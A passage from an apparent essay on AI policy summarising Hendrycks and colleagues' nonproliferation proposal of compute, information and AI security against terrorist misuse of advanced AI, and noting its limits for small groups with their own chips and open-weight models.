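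Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect deterrence to work on terrorists and other rogue actors. They instead propose nonproliferation, modelled on how governments guard nuclear, chemical and biological materials, with three kinds of security. Compute security means tracking advanced chips, licensing their export, and building in features that could disable chips that end up in the wrong place. Information security protects the parameters of the most capable models from thieves and from the developer's own staff. AI security covers safeguards in the models, such as refusing dangerous requests, and checks on customers who want to use sensitive abilities in fields like virology.

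These proposals apply to chip factories, developers' servers and customers' accounts, which governments and companies still control. Great powers that distrust each other could adopt them in parallel, since each has its own reasons to keep such abilities from terrorists. But the proposals would do little about the twenty people, who already have their chips and may be able to start from an open-weight model.
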